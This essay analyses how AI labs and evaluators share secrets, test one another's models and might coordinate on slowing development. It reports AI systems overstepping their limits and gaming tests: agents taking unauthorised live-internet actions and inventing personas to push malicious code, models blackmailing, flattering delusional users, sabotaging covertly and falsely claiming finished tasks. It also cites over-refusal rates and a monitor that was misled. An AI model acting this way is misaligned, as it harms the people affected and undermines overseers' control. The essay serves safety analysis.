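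The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. Its warning about relying on one supplier is fair, because that supplier's mistakes can affect every lab that uses it. But the article understates the models' role, given Anthropic's later findings, and its account can't explain OpenAI's internal test.

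AISI's case weakens the assumption that a government tester will be safer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the security alert, but the agents had been acting this way for three days, since 25 July.

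AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. An evaluator can make this mistake without leaking any secrets, so a developer that checks only how well the evaluator guards confidential files won't catch it.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its test systems, tighter limits on access to model weights, and monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during tests that use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which should help when the people who notice a problem lack the authority to act.

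Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of organisations that test those models with reduced safeguards:

- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Make sure the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible one tend to look for other routes.
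- Tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes outside the agreed limits.

Anthropic has resumed outside tests under these rules and says it follows them itself. The rules would probably have prevented Anthropic's own incidents. But one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to see whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

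### Ways to share less

The simplest protection is a non-disclosure agreement. It defines which information is confidential, how the evaluator may use it, when the evaluator must delete it, and how soon the evaluator must report a breach. The developer can then sue over a leak, which gives the evaluator a reason to be careful. However, an agreement does nothing to prevent theft by outsiders, and a broad one can stop an evaluator from warning the public.

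Need-to-know limits reduce what a leak can reveal. The developer lists the questions the evaluator has to answer, then gives each member of the evaluator's team only the material needed for their part. It logs what they open and closes their accounts automatically on an agreed date. But an evaluator may not know which records matter until it has looked at some others.

A developer can keep its records in a room on its own premises, where evaluators read them on company computers and leave with only their approved notes. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) considered on-site work the preferred format but not yet feasible. METR has since worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. An on-site room suits documents and interviews well, but evaluators may not be able to use their own software there, and the company can see what they look at.

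With remote access, the weights never leave the developer's servers. The evaluator sends a request, such as to fine-tune the model on certain data or measure its internal activity while it answers a question. The servers run the request and return only the result. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access when the evaluator can run any analysis it likes without copying the weights. The developer still has to limit what the servers return, because a thief with enough of the model's answers could train an imitation, and detailed probabilities can reveal something about the model's design.

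Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control on their list to the developer. This makes sense for access to the developer's servers, but the weaknesses at METR were in METR's own software. An evaluator that keeps transcripts on its own computers has to protect them itself, however well the developer guards the weights.

### Why evaluators need secrets too

Remote access protects the developer, but it also lets the developer see the evaluator's questions. A developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model complies with 20 of the 100 dangerous requests in a test. The developer picks 75 of those 100 requests at random and trains the model to refuse them. The model will now comply with about 5 of the 100 and look four times safer. If the training doesn't carry over to other requests, the model will still comply with 20% of new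 ones.

Test questions can also be dangerous in themselves. A government's questions about biological weapons, for example, may reveal what it knows or fears.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. Let *P* be the information a party wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other party, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem when both of these are true:

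*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to hide. For instance, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, while the developer wants to see the test questions to check that the test is sound.

Some of these conflicts have simple solutions. An evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one the public gets, but a detailed version history might reveal how the developer built it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which identifies the model without describing it. The evaluator would still need a way to check that the developer hadn't given two different models the same ID.

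Developers can promise, even by contract, not to record an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator usually can't verify that they kept the promise. When the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3, they used only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully secret one.

### Sealing the test inside an enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data sealed while a computer processes it and proves which code ran. It can protect the developer and the evaluator at the same time:

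1. The two sides agree on a program to run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The hardware loads the program into a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. It then produces a signed fingerprint of the code.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. If it does, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program decrypts both inside the sealed area and puts the questions to the model.
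5. Only the results that both sides agreed to release come out.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial that the nonprofit ran in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's own model, and the questions were also public, so neither side had real secrets to protect.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind used an enclave to protect real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model and Google could not see their questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unreleased questions from MLCommons, a group that maintains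 AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions. Google also could not see the model's answers.

The pilot shows that a company and an evaluator can run a fixed list of questions without either exposing its secrets. It doesn't show that an investigator could explore a much larger model this way, following up each surprise with a new experiment. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker and the code they inspected. And an enclave protects the program inside it but doesn't contain it, so a hacking test would still need separate barriers between the program and the internet.

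Sealing a test also makes it harder to supervise, because a developer that can't see the questions or answers can't tell whether an evaluator is collecting answers to train an imitation, or whether the model has started attacking someone. One possible compromise is for evaluators to run the live monitoring themselves, as Anthropic asks them to do in its new rules. In an enclave, the two sides could include a monitor in the agreed program that releases only an alarm. The same hardware might also help rival labs check each other's promises.

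### When is security a good reason to refuse?

A developer has the strongest case for refusing evaluators access to a secret when few of its own staff can see it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each employee has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking a secret and each outside evaluator, whose computers are less secure, has a 0.5% chance. If 500 employees can already read a set of training records, the chance of a leak in a year is about 39%, and letting in six evaluators raises it to 41%. If only ten employees can copy the weights, the same six evaluators nearly quadruple the chance, from 1% to 3.9%.

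The real chances of a leak are unknown, and leaked weights would do more harm than most leaked records. But a developer can still use the comparison to check its own argument. If hundreds of its engineers can read something from their laptops, the developer will struggle to explain why an evaluator can't read it in a locked room.

A developer is also right to refuse when the evaluator can't control the test. Anthropic was right to pause outside hacking tests after the July incidents. Its pause was a good model for other refusals because Anthropic gave a reason, set conditions for ending the pause, and set rules that also applied to itself. Similarly, a developer could refuse to send an unreleased model to an evaluator that has no live monitoring, but offer to run the test on the developer's own servers.

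Developers can meet most other requests in ways that expose less. An evaluator that asks for the weights usually wants to measure or change something inside the model, which it can do through remote access. If it wants to run a fixed test that the developer can't see, an enclave may be enough. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team, but it could tell the team whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. That would tell a thief little about how to build the model.

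These substitutes aren't always enough. An investigator looking for the cause of an incident may need to search records that nobody thought to include, which a narrow connection or a fixed program won't allow. In that case, the developer should offer a room on its premises before refusing access. Hurel and colleagues also reject blanket restrictions and recommend matching the protection to the threat.

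Strict security requirements could shut out small evaluators, which may be unable to afford a head of security or outside consultants. If the developer hosts the work on its own systems, these evaluators have less to protect, but they will need some assurance that the developer isn't reading their tests.

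## What rival labs can safely share and test for each other

A rival lab can easily afford the security staff that small evaluators lack, and its engineers already know how to test a frontier model. But it can also use a developer's secrets immediately, whereas secrets shared with a nonprofit would help a competitor only if the nonprofit leaked them. Labs that want to cooperate on safety therefore have to choose carefully what they show each other.

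### Five ways to cooperate

This table starts with the form of cooperation that exposes a lab least.

| Form of cooperation | What it exposes | What a lab gains by being honest | What it could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | Research ideas, and tests that others can train on | Outsiders find its mistakes, and rivals' models become safer | It uses everyone else's work and publishes only what makes it look good |
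| Warning of threats | What its monitoring can detect | Warnings in return, and fewer successful attackers | It lets a rival suffer an attack, or wastes the rival's time with a false alarm |
| Reporting incidents | Failures that customers, journalists and courts may hold against it | Rivals look for the same failure and report their own | It learns from others' reports and hides its own failures |
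| Testing each other's released models | Weak points behind the safety filters, and thousands of answers to copy | Its own model gets a fresh set of tests | It trains on the answers, or exaggerates the faults it finds |
| Opening unreleased models | New abilities, launch plans and flaws that nobody has fixed | Early warning of a danger that could discredit the whole industry | It copies features, times its own launch to match, or delays the rival's launch with a false alarm |

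The order reflects how much a rival could learn from each item. A company's lawyers might put incident reports last because a frank account of a failure may become evidence in a lawsuit, whereas any customer can already probe a released model.

Safety methods are usually the easiest thing for a lab to publish. A lab loses little when a competitor copies its way of catching a deceptive model, and it benefits if the competitor's next model causes no scandal. But competitors can train their models to pass a published test, and a lab gives up an advantage when it publishes a safety method that also improves its products.

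### Threats that face every lab

Warnings work best when the same attacker threatens everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Such a letter reveals no secrets, but it is too general to help a rival stop a particular attack.

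The labs have shared more specific information about people who copy their models. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum about distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one using the stronger model's answers. Someone banned by one lab for this can open an account at another, so all three benefit from knowing that person's methods. A lab would gain little by withholding what it knows, because a cheap imitation of a competitor's model would take customers from both labs.

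This shared interest extends only to outsiders. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. The forum is much better suited to comparing notes on an outsider running many fake accounts than to handling complaints about another member.

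The two companies' joint statement of 5 December 2026 shows how rivals can cooperate without revealing much to each other. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both labs had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and each company told the US government. In the statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They don't say that they showed each other their findings.

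If the labs didn't show each other their discoveries, neither had to trust its rival with a dangerous secret, because the government could compare the two itself. By announcing together, they also avoided a race for credit in which each might have revealed more than the other. Both promised to move their own systems to safer cryptography by the first half of 2027, which each lab would want to do regardless of what the other did.

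The labs had another interest in common. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The statement defends that research by arguing that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This may well be true, but agreeing on how to answer a government doesn't show that the two companies would be candid with each other.

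### Who reports first?

Incident reports are harder to get because reporting hurts the lab that does it and mostly benefits its rivals. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face probably did more for Anthropic's safety than for OpenAI's reputation, because Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had also broken into real systems.

Suppose five labs each have one incident to report. A lab that reports loses 5 points from bad publicity, and each of the other four gains 3. If all five report, each gains 12 and loses 5, for a net gain of 7. But a lab that keeps quiet while the others report keeps all 12. If every lab reasons this way, nobody reports and nobody gains. A penalty for silence would have to be greater than 5 to make reporting the better choice, and the labs have no such penalty among themselves.

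Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, has cited airlines as a precedent for companies helping each other on safety. In September he said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption to share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. The exemption would remove a legal worry, but labs may still choose not to report embarrassing incidents.

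### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the tests, so the results apply to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app as customers used them.

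*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic did much of its testing with an AI agent. A version of Claude invented situations and played the user in long conversations, and another copy scored the tested model's behavior. For each model, the misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

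Anthropic found none of the models, including its own, "egregiously misaligned". It judged o3 as well behaved as its own models or better in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because they often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event or making a bomb. A simple direct request was usually enough, though the tests also gave the models background instructions that encouraged them to comply. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments to a 68-year-old retired widow who had said she was worried about volatility.

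Some of the results favoured one company and some the other:

- All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In extreme cases they encouraged users who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this especially often.
- o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.
- In a modified version of Anthropic's blackmail test, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.
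- Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at carrying out sabotage without a monitor noticing, though Anthropic thought most of the gap came from its test software, which handicapped OpenAI's models.

OpenAI (2025) focused more on whether models follow instructions and get facts right. Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 on a test of keeping a password secret. In factual tests without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. They made fewer false statements as a result, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in a test about real people.

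OpenAI also ran each model 100 times through each of 13 scenarios designed to elicit scheming, such as falsely claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and OpenAI found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

### How much the exercise can show

Neither company tried to rank the models precisely, and their reports give good reasons not to. Anthropic used a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. OpenAI's automatic grader wrongly marked some of Claude's polite refusals as failures. After checking by hand, OpenAI attributed most of Claude's apparent weakness in one set of jailbreak tests to these grading errors.

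Access was also uneven. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and noticed that Opus 4 tended to avoid the language of deception even while deceiving someone. Anthropic couldn't use any test that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

Labs design tests around the faults they already know. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios with Claude's weaknesses in mind, and OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. Such tests may miss the different faults of a competitor's model, so even an honest rival could give that model a better result than it deserves.

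The exercise couldn't influence any decision to release a model, since all six models tested were already public. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which the exercise didn't cover. OpenAI also wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities. That is useful confirmation, but it suggests the findings didn't surprise OpenAI much.

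The companies disagreed about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and wanted more standard software for the next round. Bowman and colleagues wrote that coordinating directly takes a lot of work and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought labs could help more people by publishing their tests. This seems right for released models, because a lab can run a rival's published tests on its own model with the proper software and full access to the model's reasoning. The lab would have to run them honestly, which is a reason to have the rival run them at least occasionally.

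### Attempts to do it again

Neither company appears to have published a second exercise, but The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that they discussed a legally binding agreement in 2026. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each would have accessed the other's commercial models through the ordinary API and promised not to keep data from the tests.

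Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai described the negotiations as continuing in late September. A Taiwanese summary of the original report, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, placed the talks earlier in the year and said it was unclear whether the companies had reached a deal. It added that the story came from one person and that the agreement would have excluded unreleased models. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeated a podcast's claim that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Because that claim is third-hand, we can safely conclude only that no testing under such a deal has come to light. Even if signed, the deal would have made the 2025 exercise more binding but would not have opened models closer to release for testing.

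Ehsan suggests two obstacles to rival labs testing each other's models. One is distillation, because a tester collects the kind of answers needed to copy the model, and a promise to delete them is hard to verify. The other is legal liability. If a lab released a model after a rival had warned it in writing, there would be a record that it knew of the danger. Only labs that join a testing scheme take on this risk, so Ehsan concludes that a voluntary scheme is likely to be unstable and that a rule for all labs would remove the unfairness.

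The liability is part of the idea's appeal for the public. A lab risks little by ignoring a private warning, but it would have to think hard about one that a court might read later.

Elon Musk has proposed going much further. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk had suggested leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and review one another's models before release. By September he wanted SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to run automated tests on each other's models. He compared this to having competitors mark your homework and admitted that his rivals had not agreed to it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

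Automated tests would reveal less about a model than letting a rival's engineers explore it freely. In principle, a lab could run a competitor's questions inside a secure enclave, as Google did with outside evaluators, and release only the scores. The competitor would still learn roughly how capable the unreleased model was and could guess from the test request that a launch was near.

### Is a competitor a good auditor?

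Besides its skill, a competitor has other advantages over most of the evaluators that labs now use. It has a strong motive to look for faults, isn't hoping for another contract from the developer, and can pay for its own computing.

A rival lab also has a motive to learn secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed ways to keep embedded evaluators from carrying information to rivals, such as having employees watch them work or barring them from working at two labs at the same time. If a lab needs such precautions for a nonprofit that might talk to a competitor, it can hardly give the competitor's own staff the same access. A rival is therefore a poor choice for reading internal records or studying how a developer trains its models, however capable the rival's engineers are.

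Exaggeration is the easiest problem to deal with when a competitor does the testing. If the competitor has to hand over the exact prompts and settings behind each accusation, the model's developer can repeat the test, and so can anyone else once the model is public. A false accusation would then waste some time and embarrass the accuser. The labs can also reduce unconscious bias. In Anthropic's tests, the copy of Claude that scored the conversations usually couldn't see which company's model it was scoring. This prevents the crudest kind of favouritism, though Claude might still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

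Leniency is harder to detect because nobody else can check a flaw that a rival keeps to itself. Suppose two labs each find two serious flaws in the other's model. For each published flaw, the model's developer loses 10 and the lab that found it gains 3 from new customers. If both labs publish everything, each loses 20 and gains 6, which leaves it 14 worse off than if both had kept quiet.

A lab that expects only one exchange has a reason to publish its findings, because it gains by publishing whatever the other lab does. Labs that expect to test each other every year can punish each other for candour, so they may both come to keep quiet. Repeated dealings usually make partners more reliable, but here they could lead the labs to protect each other at the expense of everyone who uses their models.

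Nothing in the 2025 reports suggests that the labs agreed to go easy on each other, and both reports contain unfavorable findings about the other lab's models. But the companies did exchange results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. That is sensible, but in a regular scheme it would also give each lab a chance to ask the other to soften its findings. To guard against this, each lab could deposit its full findings with a government institute before seeing the other's. The labs could still correct errors, but the institute would know what they had removed.

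A lab should give a competitor's criticism more weight than its praise, provided the criticism comes with evidence. For example, a lab should take a rival's reproducible jailbreak very seriously, but it shouldn't cite the rival's failure to find one as a reason to launch.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators have inspected one another for decades. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes people from other companies' plants visits each site, watches the staff work and grades the plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but the operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare.

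The operators have a strong financial reason to care about each other's safety. If the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's own insurance, federal law makes the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. As a backstop, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

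Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows how much the regulator matters. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior managers were to blame, and its two top executives soon left. The company took its peers' criticism seriously only after the regulator had closed the plant.

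Reactor safety has improved a great deal since INPO began. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to around one or fewer by the late 1990s. INPO isn't the only reason, because federal regulation became stricter over the same period and owners lose money whenever a reactor stops.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

After a leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry feared for its reputation. In 1988 its main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed every member to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The association didn't require outside inspections in the early years, and members that didn't follow the codes faced no clear penalty.

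In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results using the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 factories reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members of the programme tended to be dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. The whole industry became cleaner during those years, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They concluded that such programmes are hard to make work without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the reputation and then do little to improve.

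Companies chose whether to join, so the study can't show exactly what members would have done without the programme. The factories also reported their own emissions, so members would look worse than they were if they became more honest in their reporting. Still, the data don't support the hope that a public commitment and peer pressure are enough.

### Which conditions AI labs meet

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies, 1988–1996 | Frontier AI labs, December 2026 |
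|---|---|---|---|
| Members pay for one another's accidents | Yes, by law | No, though they share a reputation | No, though they share a reputation |
| People from other members inspect the work | Yes, on site | Not required | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models once |
| A bad result costs money | Yes, through insurance | Not under the programme | Not under any agreement between labs |
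| A regulator can stop unsafe work | Yes, by closing the plant | Regulators enforced pollution law but not the programme's codes | No federal agency has comparable power over models |
| Members have little to steal from each other | Mostly | No | No |

The labs look more like the chemical companies on most of these conditions. Like Responsible Care, the White House accord is a public promise with no penalty for breaking it. The accord requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care at first did not, but that auditor won't be another lab.

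The last row may be the hardest to change. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio who inspected a plant in Georgia had no customers to win there. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would be studying her employer's closest competitor. Peer inspectors of AI labs would probably have to avoid training methods and focus on areas where the labs have less to hide, such as whether someone answers security alerts at night or whether a test environment is really offline.

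Governments could change the first row by making labs share the cost of accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident does $10 billion of damage. The lab responsible pays the first $2 billion, and five labs, including that one, split the rest equally. Each of the other four would owe $1.6 billion. A lab would then gain by spending $5 million a year on inspecting a rival if this cut the yearly chance of such an accident by more than about 0.3 percentage points. It would also have good reason to report what it found.

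The lab at fault would pay only $3.6 billion of the $10 billion, so it might take less care than if it had to pay it all. Nuclear operators face the same temptation, but they also have a regulator that can close a careless plant. Without such a regulator, careful labs could pay for damage caused by a reckless lab that ignored their inspectors.

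## When rivals can rely on each other to slow down

Testing a rival's model takes some staff time, but a lab that slows its own work could lose customers, researchers and its lead. The public also gains little if the other labs carry on. A lab willing to slow down therefore has to predict what its rivals will do. How sure it needs to be that they will hold back depends on what it would want to do if they did.

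### Two games that are easy to confuse

Suppose two labs each choose between holding back and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. In an assurance game, each lab prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. The table gives invented payoffs for one of the labs.

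| Game and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 1 |
| Assurance game: hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 2 by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, so the lab will hold back only if there is a penalty for cheating. In the assurance game, that certainty is enough to make the lab hold back, because it would lose 2 by racing.

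A lab that is unsure whether its rival will hold back can use Coleman's formula. In the assurance game, holding back gains 2 if the rival does the same and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the lab should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1/3. If the payoff for being left behind were −3 instead of 0, the loss would be 4 and the threshold would rise to 2/3.

### Which game are the labs playing?

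At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did, as in an assurance game. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits when its rivals slow down, so its chief executive would have reason to say the same thing.

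In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

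Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treats this pressure as a sign of a prisoner's dilemma. But a lab that slows down alone loses in both games. The games differ in what a lab would do once the others had slowed down, and the pressure the signatories described doesn't show that.

Labs' actions are better evidence, though they are mixed. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Both companies acted without a promise from their rivals, so labs will give up something when a danger seems close. But Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. And no lab stopped in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for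 a six-month pause.

Experiments can show how people behave in a race, but they can't reveal real labs' payoffs, because the researchers choose the payoffs. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice always has the higher payoff within a round, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people took more risks when they were behind. If labs do the same, the leader may be in an assurance game while the lab chasing it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

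A lab can't see its rivals' payoffs, which may change as the danger grows, so it is safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma. An arrangement that restrains labs that want to cheat should also work for labs that don't.

### How far rivals go in *Racing to Ruin*

Fudenberg and Koh model two identical firms. Each develops its technology at a steady speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

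A firm compares how fast further development raises its profits with the rate at which disaster might strike. In one of the paper's examples, more advanced technology enlarges the market, raising profits by 0.3 per unit of technology. For two firms with equally advanced technology, taking customers from the rival adds another 0.5 per unit. The disaster rate at technology level *t* is 0.2e^(0.4*t*).

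If the firms always split the market evenly, they would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.3, at a level of about 1.0. Competition for customers can keep them going until the rate reaches 0.8, at a level of about 3.5.

Competition still takes the technology further than the firms would like, but not past that ceiling if each firm can see immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will want to stop too, because the rival will no longer have to keep up with anyone.

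When a firm stops, it loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing. If the news travels slowly enough, the limit can disappear, because there is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) in which both race until disaster. If the news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. On average they overshoot the ceiling by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion as the delay gets shorter.

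So far, each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. They use "trust" to mean the belief that a rival is rational and will stop when stopping serves its interests. This belief is closer to assurance than to trust in a rival's commitments.

The next table applies their formulas to their example values, with news taking 2 units of time on average.

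| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms may still race forever, but the maximum chance of this falls quickly as trust rises |

If the chance of rationality is 50%, two rational firms would race forever at most about 4% of the time. These thresholds are low because, in the example, mutual restraint is worth more than eight times as much as mutual racing, so even a small chance of achieving it justifies the risk. They are not estimates for real labs.

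Oddly, getting news sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, rational firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, each firm prefers to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would soon follow.

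Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats the paper as a case for transparency and verification, though he also notes in *Import AI 468* that these can help or backfire. The paper supports his view most clearly if checks are fast or the labs already trust each other fairly well. Between very suspicious rivals, a modest improvement in monitoring might only lead each to wait for the other.

The model leaves out that there are more than two frontier labs, that they can slow down without stopping, and that they disagree about how dangerous their work is. A lab that thinks the risk is tiny would act just like the "crazy" type. The omission that matters most is that labs can restart after stopping. Anthropic's delays, for example, are temporary. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if labs could restart, the threat of restarting might make an earlier stop possible or might keep the race going past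 the ceiling, but they leave this to later work.

### What keeps a lab honest over time

Game theorists usually model cooperation that can break down as a repeated game between the same players. In each round, a lab gets R if both labs hold back, P if both race, and T if it cheats by racing while the other holds back. The lab values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each round that it cheats, its rival detects the cheating with probability q, and detection ends the cooperation for good.

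Suppose both labs are holding back and one considers cheating for a single round. It would gain T − R immediately. With probability q, its rival would find out, and from the next round on the lab would get P instead of R. That loss is worth δ(R − P) in the next round, δ²(R − P) in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

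q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the usual form:

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

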